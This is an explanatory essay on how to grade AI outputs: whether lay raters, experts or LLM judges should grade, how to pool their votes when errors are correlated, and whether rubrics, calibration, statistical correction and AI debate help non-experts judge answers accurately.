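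The professors' shared preference for LLM answers may reflect a professional standard or just a liking for longer answers, which won more often, though length and other features of the writing explained only part of the LLMs' lead. Professors whose own answers were popular with colleagues didn't judge noticeably differently from those whose answers were unpopular, so there is no sign that the best teachers saw flaws the others missed. But no students took part, and the study didn't measure learning. Only 16 of the 60 professors who taught from the relevant textbook agreed to participate, and professors from the highest-ranked law schools were overrepresented.

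*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work products such as legal documents, slide decks and spreadsheets, extended this kind of comparison to 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared an AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour on average.

These graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement would be 50% if both graders chose at random between the AI and the human, and about 56% if they chose at random among AI, human and tie. The professionals were therefore only about a third to two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for chance and can handle ordered scores, though Patwardhan and colleagues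 say the ordering makes the usual chance-corrected statistics less applicable.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how graders weighed different qualities. Besides correctness, they often considered style, layout and relevance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Two accountants could notice the same attractive slides and wrong total but choose different winners, because one expects the client to fix the total and the other expects the client to rely on it.

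In GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, only 5 points less than they agreed with each other. GDPval had no lay graders, so we don't know whether an untrained person would have done as well. Preferring one piece of work to another also doesn't establish that either is good enough to use. *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional tasks, instead requires the work to meet every item in a rubric written for the task. An appeal letter that GDPval's graders preferred to a human's would still fail under that rule if it left out one required document.

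### Whose standard should count

The best argument for the profession's standard is that users often can't predict how an output will affect them. The person who wrote about their sister knows that the reply felt kind, but not whether hearing "she is selfish" will make the next family dinner worse. A counsellor has seen many such quarrels and may know how they usually go. Professional standards can also protect people who aren't users, such as the sister, who has an interest in what the chatbot says about her that the user's satisfaction rating doesn't measure.

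Users' preferences can also be unstable. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 computer science students to judge the "quality" of LLM responses, without defining the term. Each student rated responses one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same responses in pairs. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as one of the options. When the two differ, a researcher who uses preference as the standard has to decide which one is the student's real preference.

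But experts can share a view and still be wrong. The empathy experts agreed about which replies would make people feel understood, and the people themselves often reported something else. Users know how a reply made them feel, which is information that training can't provide. Readers likewise know whether they enjoyed a story. A writer's objection to a cliché is useful criticism, but it doesn't show that the reader was bored. Expert standards can also include professional habits that don't help the people the profession serves, and neither agreement among experts nor years of training would reveal them.

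The two sides disagree most about benefit, which is also the question that evidence could do the most to settle. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive replies that endorse or reframe their complaints, then ask weeks later how they and their relationships were doing. Salinas and colleagues propose a similar trial for law courses, in which only some students would get AI support. If counsellors' grades predicted who did better and users' ratings didn't, there would be good reason to prefer the counsellors' grades even when users object. If users' ratings predicted it just as well, hiring counsellors as graders would need another justification, such as fairness to the sister.

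## How many lay raters equal one expert

A tester can often hire several other people for the price of one expert. Cecil and Freedman paid medical experts $130 an hour and first-pass annotators at least $18, so an hour of expert time cost as much as up to seven hours of annotator time. Whether several lay raters can replace an expert depends on how accurate each one is and whether they make the same mistakes.

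### Counting votes

Suppose lay raters each mark an answer as right or wrong, and the tester goes with the majority. Each rater gives the correct verdict 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. A panel of three reaches the correct verdict if all three are correct (0.65³ = 27.5%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 44.4%), which adds up to 72%. The same calculation for other panels gives:

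| Each rater is correct | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of the time | 72% | 76% | 85% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 41% | 37% |

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, their majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and approaches certainty (summarised in Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger panel makes the majority less accurate.

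A majority vote needs many more raters when each is only slightly better than chance. To be correct 95% of the time, it needs nearly 30 independent raters who are each correct 65% of the time, but about 270 who are each correct 55% of the time. *Minority Reports* (2025) explains the difference by deriving bounds that show a majority's error rate falls roughly exponentially as raters are added, but very slowly if each rater's accuracy is close to 50%.

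Real lay raters can be good enough for this to work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided how many people the word "they" referred to in a text. Crowdworkers were correct 69.0% of the time and local students with expertise in English 80.8%. If the crowdworkers' mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be correct at least 82% of the time, slightly more often than one student. (Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, so paying extra for that label would have bought nothing.)

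A lay rater can grade well over half of all answers correctly and still miss most of the bad ones. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, lay raters accepted 95% of the high-accuracy medical answers but caught only 13% of the low-accuracy ones. At that rate, a majority vote of five independent raters would catch about 2% of the low-accuracy answers, fewer than a single rater would catch alone.

The panel would do better if the tester rejected an answer whenever at least one of the five patients objected. It would then catch 50% of the low-accuracy answers, but it would also reject 23% of the good ones. That is too many false alarms for a final grade, but the rule may be a sensible way to choose which answers a physician should read. The 50% figure is optimistic because it assumes that each patient's chance of noticing a problem doesn't depend on whether the others missed it.

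### Averaging numbers

The usual way to pool grades on a scale is to take the mean. How much this helps depends on three quantities. The bias, b, is how far lay raters' grades are from the reference on average, for example because they grade everything generously. The variance, σ², is how much one rater's errors vary around that bias. The correlation, ρ, is how much different raters' errors rise and fall together across answers. It is high if most patients overrate the same answers because they lack the same facts.

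The expected squared error of the mean of n raters is then

expected squared error = b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

The second part is the variance of the mean error. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking the mean divides that total by n², which gives ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ n. As n grows, the last term, which comes from errors that differ between raters, shrinks towards zero, but b² and ρσ² stay the same.

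Suppose a lay rater's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point (σ² = 1) and an unbiased expert's have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The expert's expected squared error is then 0.36.

| Lay raters averaged | No bias, independent errors | No bias, ρ = 0.2 | Bias of 0.5 points, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
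| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

It takes three lay raters to match the expert in the second column and five in the third. In the last column, no number of lay raters is enough. A tester who knew the direction and size of the bias could subtract it, but measuring it requires some answers with trusted grades.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) made the general point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with related errors are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. Under the formula above, ignoring bias, that number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, seven raters equal 3.2 independent ones, and a thousand equal just under five.

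Kohli applied this measure to nine LLM judges from seven model families. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong.

People did better in three such tests, where Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the reference answer was the majority label of 100 people from the same pool, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out these shared mistakes, which do the most harm to a lay panel, and it comes from a task that needs no specialist knowledge.

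### Weighting raters without an answer key

A majority vote counts careless raters as much as careful ones. The Dawid-Skene model tries to work out who is careful even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed it for errors in patient records. It works in a loop:

1. Estimate the true labels, usually starting from a majority vote.
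2. Treat those estimates as correct and work out each rater's error rates, meaning how often they pass a bad answer and how often they fail a good one. Estimate the overall share of bad answers too.
3. Use the error rates to re-estimate the true labels, giving better raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the estimates from step 2 are that Ana fails 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, while Ben and Carl each fail 60% of bad answers and 40% of good ones. Ana fails an answer that Ben and Carl pass. The probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is bad and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is good. If half of all answers are bad, this one has an 80% chance of being bad, so the model fails it despite the majority vote. If only a tenth are bad, the chance is 31%, and the model passes it.

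*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when several annotators label the same items and probably have different biases. The model fails when most annotators share a mistake. Suppose ten patients and a pharmacist grade 100 answers, of which 20 contain an overdose that only the pharmacist recognises. The majority passes all 20, so step 1 labels them good. Step 2 then counts the patients as right on all 20 and the pharmacist as wrong, so step 3 gives the pharmacist less weight. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because each round starts from the patients' mistake.

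The model assumes that raters' votes are independent given the true label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three LLM judges, two of which share training data and prompts. When those two agree, Dawid-Skene counts their votes as separate pieces of evidence and can produce the wrong label.

How much the model helps therefore depends on the raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve annotators, two of whom were usually wrong. With five annotators per item, majority voting was 87.3% accurate and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, Dawid-Skene's advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. Simulated annotators don't share blind spots unless the simulation includes them. With Kohli's nine real LLM judges, Dawid-Skene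 did slightly worse than majority voting on one test (70.7% vs. 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% vs. 88.7%).

Adding a few answers with trusted labels makes the method safer, because the tester can then measure raters' error rates directly. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues did this with crowdworkers in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). Weighting votes by the measured error rates raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on one task and 3.4 on another. In the overdose example, a few known overdoses would show the tester that the pharmacist was the one to trust.

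### Four non-experts per expert

Snow and colleagues' paper is also the best-known source for an estimate of how many lay raters equal one expert. Ten workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. The researchers calculated how well one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other five, then how many workers' ratings they had to average to get a correlation at least as high.

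| Quality rated | One expert | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | More than 10 |

Across all seven types of rating, it took an average of four workers to match one expert. The workers' 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total.

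The ratio of four lay raters to one expert does not hold generally, even within this study. Most people can recognise sadness in a headline without training, so the workers probably shared few errors. The experts were also easy to match on some emotions, since a single expert's anger ratings correlated at only 0.459 with those of the other experts. Constant bias doesn't affect correlation, so the table can't show whether the workers' ratings were too high or too low overall.

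In another of the study's tasks, workers chose which meaning of "president" a sentence used. Their majority vote differed from the expert label in only one of 177 cases, and in that case the expert label was wrong. The sentence was about the Egyptian president, but the expert label was the sense for the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

More recent work also finds that lay raters' votes on everyday language come close to an expert's view. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled hate speech in German TikTok comments, and an expert labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of these comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's kappa was 0.73 with the majority and averaged 0.65 with individual crowdworkers.

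### German restaurant reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators identified the topics a sentence mentioned, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. For the crowdworker and student labels, the researchers took a majority vote among three people from each group. For the LLM labels, they had Gemma 3 27B label each sentence five times and took the majority vote. The expert was one doctoral student who had done this kind of labelling before.

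The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences labelled by two experts. The table gives results for one of them, a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B. All figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missing and incorrect labels.

| Source of labels | Agreement within the group, harder task | Model's score, easier task | Model's score, harder task |
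|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| LLM | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Three crowdworkers were nearly as useful as the expert on the easier task but 6 points behind on the harder one. The LLM's five runs agreed with each other far more than the students did, but its labels produced a slightly worse model. Running the same LLM five times mostly repeats its mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

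The voting rule may explain part of the crowdworkers' deficit. It kept a label only if a majority chose the same topic, the same sentiment and exactly the same words. If three people mark "waiter", "the waiter" and "the friendly waiter", they have all understood the sentence, but the rule keeps none of their labels. The crowdworkers' and students' datasets did contain noticeably fewer labels than the other two. The same problem arises when graders write comments or highlight errors in an AI's answer, so a tester has to decide what counts as the same error before counting votes.

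The expert also had two advantages over the lay groups. The expert started with labels from an earlier project, accepting about 93% of them unchanged, and was already familiar with the conventions for which words to mark. Knowing those conventions is expertise in labelling, not in restaurants, and lay raters could presumably be taught some of it.

The crowdworkers cost £0.41 per sentence for three sets of labels. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that an LLM run on the researchers' own hardware costs at most a quarter of a US cent. On the easier task, paying an expert to gain less than a point would be hard to justify. On the harder task, the expert's labels produced the best model in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the best model was Gemma prompted with examples it had labelled itself.

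### Median or mean

Testers who pool forecasts have to choose between the mean and the median. Suppose five people give the chance of an unlikely event as 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 60%. The mean is 15% and the median is 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the mean has a worse Brier score (0.0225) than the median (0.0025). Large errors on unlikely events are overestimates, because someone who should say 5% can be 55 points too high but at most 5 points too low. One careless answer can therefore pull the mean much closer to 50% while barely changing the median.

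*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasts about world events. On average, each question had 49 forecasts from the public and eight from superforecasters.

| Group | Brier score of the mean | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |

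Switching from the mean to the median improved the public's score by 0.0136 and the superforecasters' by 0.0013. The public probably gained more because it gave more wild answers, which affect the median less than the mean. The switch required no extra data and closed more than a quarter of the gap between the public's mean and the superforecasters' median.

The rest of the gap remained even though the public panel was six times as large. With 49 forecasts per question, most of the random error should already have cancelled out. The remaining error was probably shared, so recruiting another 49 similar people would have changed little. For example, the public may have overestimated the same dramatic events or missed the same news.

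### When to pay for several experts

The formula for averages applies to experts too. If we average the expert in the earlier example with two equally good ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the expected squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.17. If one expert costs as much as seven lay raters, the same money would buy 21 lay raters. Their expected squared error would be 0.49 with the bias of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.2, but only 0.05 with no bias and independent errors. The three experts are therefore worth the money if lay raters share mistakes that the experts don't, but not if the lay raters' errors are independent and unbiased.

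Experts must also err in different places. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts each ruled on 114 sections of chatbot answers that had been flagged as doubtful. They agreed on 81% of them, so relying on one expert instead of the other would have changed the ruling about one time in five. That is a good reason to pay for a second opinion on difficult cases, and for a third when the first two differ.

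Experts with the same training may make the same mistakes, so a second one may add less than an independent expert would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar effect in LLMs when it tested three leading models from different companies as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Among ten weaker LLM judges, the correlation was about 0.2. Some of the leading models' shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would make every good judge look wrong on the same item. Still, a tester hiring two people to check advice on medicines might learn more from a physician and a pharmacist than from two physicians who trained together.

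A more independent panel can be less accurate, though. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading LLMs with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Giving lay raters an equal vote on a panel of experts could similarly reduce its accuracy.

A tester with a fixed budget can use both experts and lay raters. Experts' time is most useful for reference grades, because an error there affects every rater and LLM judge that the tester later scores against them. For routine grading, lay raters can go first and send experts the answers they disagree about. The hate-speech results support that approach for everyday language, since the expert rarely overruled a unanimous crowd. It is riskier for medical advice. In the sections that Cecil and Freedman sent for review, a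 medical expert saw an error and a first-pass annotator saw none in 70% of comparisons, while the reverse happened in under 3%. Experts therefore also need to check a random sample of the answers that every lay rater approved.

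## Whether rubrics, training and assistance close the gap

A tester can try to make lay raters more accurate instead of paying an expert to check every answer. The patient who gave the headache answer a 5 could have caught the overdose with one line from a pharmacist: "Recommends no more than 1,000 mg of paracetamol at a time." If the line also capped the score at 2 for any answer that broke this rule, the patient wouldn't have had to judge how serious the overdose was.

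A rubric written by experts can therefore help graders notice errors and judge how much they matter. But it only covers errors that its writers thought of, which is why the rubrics in Farrow and colleagues' test so often missed dosage errors. It also makes graders' mistakes more alike. If the pharmacist had typed 10,000 mg by accident, every patient who followed the rubric would accept the overdose, and averaging their grades wouldn't correct the mistake.

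### Who should write the criteria

Szymanski and colleagues compared the criteria that experts, lay people and LLMs write for judging LLM answers. Their study, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, shows what a rubric would lack without experts. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had previously seen a dietitian or had help from a tutor. Each participant worked on three requests to an LLM, such as a request for breakfast advice or for a hint on an algebra problem. Participants wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after reading answers from three LLMs. Five LLMs also wrote criteria in the same two stages.

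For the breakfast request, one dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. The LLM-written criterion was a detailed assessment of the added sugar. A lay grader could apply the dietitian's criterion by reading the cereal packet, but to apply the LLM's criterion, the grader has to decide whether the assessment is right.

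The table shows how many criteria the average participant wrote on four subjects in nutrition, before and after reading the answers.

| Subject | Dietitians | Lay users | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | None | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | None |
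| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Lay users initially wrote about as many criteria on dietary information as the dietitians did, so they cared about facts, but none wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe. A rubric written by lay users would probably leave out the errors that lay graders most need help noticing.

The LLMs wrote many criteria, but those they wrote after reading the answers mostly described what the answers already contained, so a rubric made from them could pass a bad answer. Some of the LLMs' criteria also contradicted the experts'. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try the rest, while an LLM's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps.

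Szymanski and colleagues propose writing the criteria in stages. Experts write theirs before seeing any answers, so that a fluent answer can't lower their standards. LLMs add basic checks that an answer does everything requested, and help people turn vague preferences into statements that a grader can test. Once there are answers to read, lay users try out the product and add criteria about clarity and format, and experts look for omissions and errors if the budget allows.

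Nobody has tested this workflow, and the study didn't measure whether any of the criteria made grades more accurate. Its results also suggest that the experts' second look should be required, because the dietitians wrote more criteria about safety after reading the answers than before. One dietitian ruled out two specific diets only after an LLM had recommended them.

Graders can also interpret the same criterion differently. AACSB's *Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), a sponsored article by staff of the assessment company Peregrine, describes a test in which 10 or 11 teachers per subject scored students' answers. They agreed less on a criterion that combined assumptions, biases, other perspectives and ethics. A student who spotted a bias but ignored the ethics could get a high score from one teacher and a low score from another. Peregrine reworded the criterion, but the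 article doesn't report whether agreement improved.

### Practice and calibration

With practice items, graders mark an answer and then see the correct grade. An explanation of the grade can teach them a fact they lacked, while the grade alone mostly shows them how strict to be. In calibration sessions, graders mark the same answers and discuss where their grades differ. This mainly helps them turn an opinion of an answer into a score.

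There is little evidence on how much either method helps. RAND's administrative assistants practised on essays with known scores, but the study had no unpractised group to compare them with. Calibration can also make graders agree without making them more accurate. For example, if a confident grader wrongly insists that 2,000 mg is a normal dose, the others may also start passing answers that recommend overdoses.

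Even experts can disagree after calibration. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of teamwork in which a person does a group task with three AI teammates. An LLM steers the conversation, for example by having one teammate start an argument so that graders can see how the person handles it. Two education specialists scored people's conflict resolution and project management from 1 to 4, or marked the evidence as insufficient. After several rounds of calibration, their kappas ranged from 0.45 to 0.64.

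The specialists had to decide which remarks counted as evidence of a skill, then combine them into one score. They were grading people, but a tester who grades long conversations with a chatbot would face similar difficulties. Globerson and colleagues don't report how well the specialists agreed before the calibration sessions, so the sessions may have helped a lot or hardly at all.

Splitting a grade into many small items may be more reliable than asking for one overall score. For a separate creativity task, the researchers used 100 students' work to improve the rubric and the instructions for an LLM judge, then tested the judge on work from 180 other students. The judge and the human experts had a kappa of 0.66 on single items, scored from 0 to 2, and a correlation of 0.88 on each student's total score. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but adding up items does cancel some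 of the error in individual items, as averaging several raters does. A correlation wouldn't show whether the judge was consistently harsher than the experts.

### Correcting for severe and lenient graders

A tester can also leave the graders as they are and correct their grades afterwards. The many-facet Rasch model does this by separating the quality of an output from the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion. For pass/fail grades, it says:

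ln(chance of a pass ÷ chance of a fail) = quality − severity − difficulty

The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 when a pass and a fail are equally likely, about 1 when the chance of a pass is 73%, and about 2 when it is 88%. For a scale with more than two grades, the model uses the same equation for each step from one grade to the next, with an extra term for how hard that step is.

Suppose Ruth and Sam are grading whether chatbots' answers explain a treatment clearly. For simplicity, assume that each chatbot's answers are all equally good and that this criterion has a difficulty of 0. Ruth and Sam first grade the same 100 answers from a trial chatbot. Ruth passes 50 and Sam passes 88, so their log-odds of passing an answer are 0 and 2. They read the same answers, so the difference must come from severity. If we set their average severity to 0, Ruth's is 1 and Sam's is −1.

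Ruth then grades 100 answers from chatbot A, and Sam grades 100 from chatbot B.

| Chatbot | Grader | Passes | Log-odds | Grader's severity | Estimated quality | Expected passes from an average grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ruth | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73 |
| B | Sam | 73 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50 |

B's raw grades are higher, but an average grader would have passed more of A's answers. The same method can adjust for how hard each criterion is. If "says when to see a doctor" is a harder criterion, with a difficulty of 1, an average grader would pass 50 of A's answers on it and 27 of B's.

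The correction only works if the graders' answers overlap. If Ruth and Sam had never graded the same answers, or answers that a third grader had also marked, nobody could tell whether Ruth was severe or chatbot A was bad. The basic model also assumes that each grader is equally severe on every criterion, which isn't true of a patient who is strict about spelling but passes every answer that recommends an overdose. Researchers can find such graders by checking whose marks the model predicts badly, or by adding a term for each grader's severity on each criterion.

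More importantly, the model measures each grader's severity only relative to the others, so it can't correct a bias that they all share.

### Designing a better forecasting question

Forecasters have no output to check against a rubric, but researchers can ask them a more helpful question. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*. In 2020 they asked a representative sample of Germans whether public spending on schools should increase. Some people received no information about current spending, some were told it was €7,300 per pupil per year, and some could click to find out. The researchers then asked 127 economics professors and a separate sample of the public to forecast the share of each group that wanted more spending. Only about 8% of the professors had published on the economics of education, so their expertise was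 more in economics and research than in schools.

Some of the lay forecasters, chosen at random, got one of three kinds of help: a €1 bonus for an accurate forecast, the chance to answer the spending survey themselves first, or the result of a similar survey from 2019. In that survey, 78% of people without information about spending wanted an increase.

| Average forecast | No information | Told the amount | Could look it up |
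|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, no help | 47% | 41% | 40% |
| Lay people, answered the survey first | 48% | 42% | 42% |
| Lay people, €1 bonus | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Lay people, 2019 result | 53% | 46% | 45% |
| Economists, no help | 65% | 49% | 53% |
| **Actual result** | **77%** | **59%** | **72%** |

The 2019 result helped most. It reduced the average individual error by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the bonus and almost nothing for answering the survey first, which gave people experience of the task but no feedback. The paper describes the effect of the 2019 result as roughly twice the difference associated with higher education, but its estimates of 4.1 and 2.8 points put the ratio at about 1.5.

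Still, 4.1 points is a small gain from a hint that was within 1 point of the first answer. Someone who wrote 78% for all three groups would have been off by 1, 19 and 6 points, or 8.7 on average. The economists' average forecasts were off by 12, 10 and 19 points, or 13.7 on average. These lay forecasters could have beaten the economists by copying the number they had just read, but most of them must have forecast well below it. Perhaps they didn't believe that so many people wanted more spending, or didn't see that the old result was relevant.

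The hint also did little to improve forecasts of how information would change people's minds. Learning the amount lowered support by 18 points. The economists' forecasts implied a drop of 16 points, compared with 6 for lay people without help and 7 for those who saw the 2019 result. For people who could look the amount up, the drop was 5 points. The economists' average forecasts implied a drop of 12 points for this group and the unaided lay people's a drop of 7, so the lay people were closer, although Grewenig and colleagues write that the experts forecast both effects more accurately. The lay people may just have been lucky, since they expected small differences everywhere.

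In the chatbot example, the equivalent hint would be the previous model's share of correct doses. The physician and the patient would then start from the same sensible number but would still have to judge how much the new model had improved.

### Help from an AI

Lay graders most need help finding errors in an answer, and an AI can point out possible ones. But a patient who can't tell whether a dose is safe may also be unable to tell whether an AI's criticism of it is correct. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of an LLM argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes.

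Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate improves people's accuracy in experiments with 507 participants. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate and chose again. The researchers led about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single LLM instead argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

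The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was still low. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. So debate clearly helped people move away from false beliefs, but this experiment doesn't firmly show that it made them better than chance.

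Pooling people's choices helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined choices into group votes that gave more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right, unlike when Shekar and colleagues had people guess who wrote an answer. Across the debate and discussion experiments, people were right 61% of the time after reading a debate, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

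Debate also raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1% in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). But among participants who started with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard from a single AI adviser.

Real chatbots are usually right, so an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a harsh test. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic adviser, an LLM that participants could question and knew was right most of the time. The 192 participants got four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The LLM alone had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

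People were right 55% of the time before talking to the LLM and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. When the LLM's original answer was wrong, they got 72 of 192 questions right (38%), compared with about 82% when it was right. In 40 of those 72 cases, they noticed contradictions in the LLM's replies or used the replies to work out the answer. In another 20, the LLM gave the right answer during the conversation.

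Half of the participants first read the LLM's arguments for both possible answers. This made them less likely to adopt its original answer, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the other participants (73% compared with 69%), and their stated probabilities were less accurate (an average Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329). These scores probably use Brier's original formula, under which someone who always says 50% would score 0.50. Offering a £6 bonus made no significant difference.

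In a second experiment, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and half of them also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong.

A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, as people working with an LLM did better than either the people or the LLM alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. They suggest that people may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy works only while lay raters know things the model doesn't, which will happen less often as models improve.

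## Forecasting the results of experiments on people

In both experiments on people and AI evaluations, researchers set a task, vary the conditions and measure the results, which they can compare with people's forecasts. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 1,435 people, from professors to online workers, to forecast the results of the same experiment.

### Pressing two keys for ten minutes

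In the experiment, 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk alternately pressed "a" and "b" for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Each worker earned $1 for taking part and saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered different bonuses or encouragement. Workers with no bonus averaged 1,521 points. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points raised the average to 2,029, and 10 cents per 100 points raised it to 2,175.

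The forecasters saw these three results and forecast the other 15, by moving a slider between 1,000 and 2,500 for each. The experts were 208 academics, mostly in economics and psychology. The other forecasters were 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 business (MBA) students and 762 Mechanical Turk workers who had not been in the original experiment. Here are five of the 15 conditions:

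| Condition | Workers' average score | Experts' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 2,057 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 1,894 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,657 |
| No bonus, but a request to try as hard as possible | 1,740 | 1,757 |
| 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,709 |

DellaVigna and Pope scored the forecasts by absolute error, in points, and by rank correlation, which is 1 if a forecaster puts all the conditions in the right order.

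| Forecasters | Error of one person | Error of an average of five | Error of the whole group's average | Rank correlation of one person | Rank correlation of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 169 | 114 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 168 | 113 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
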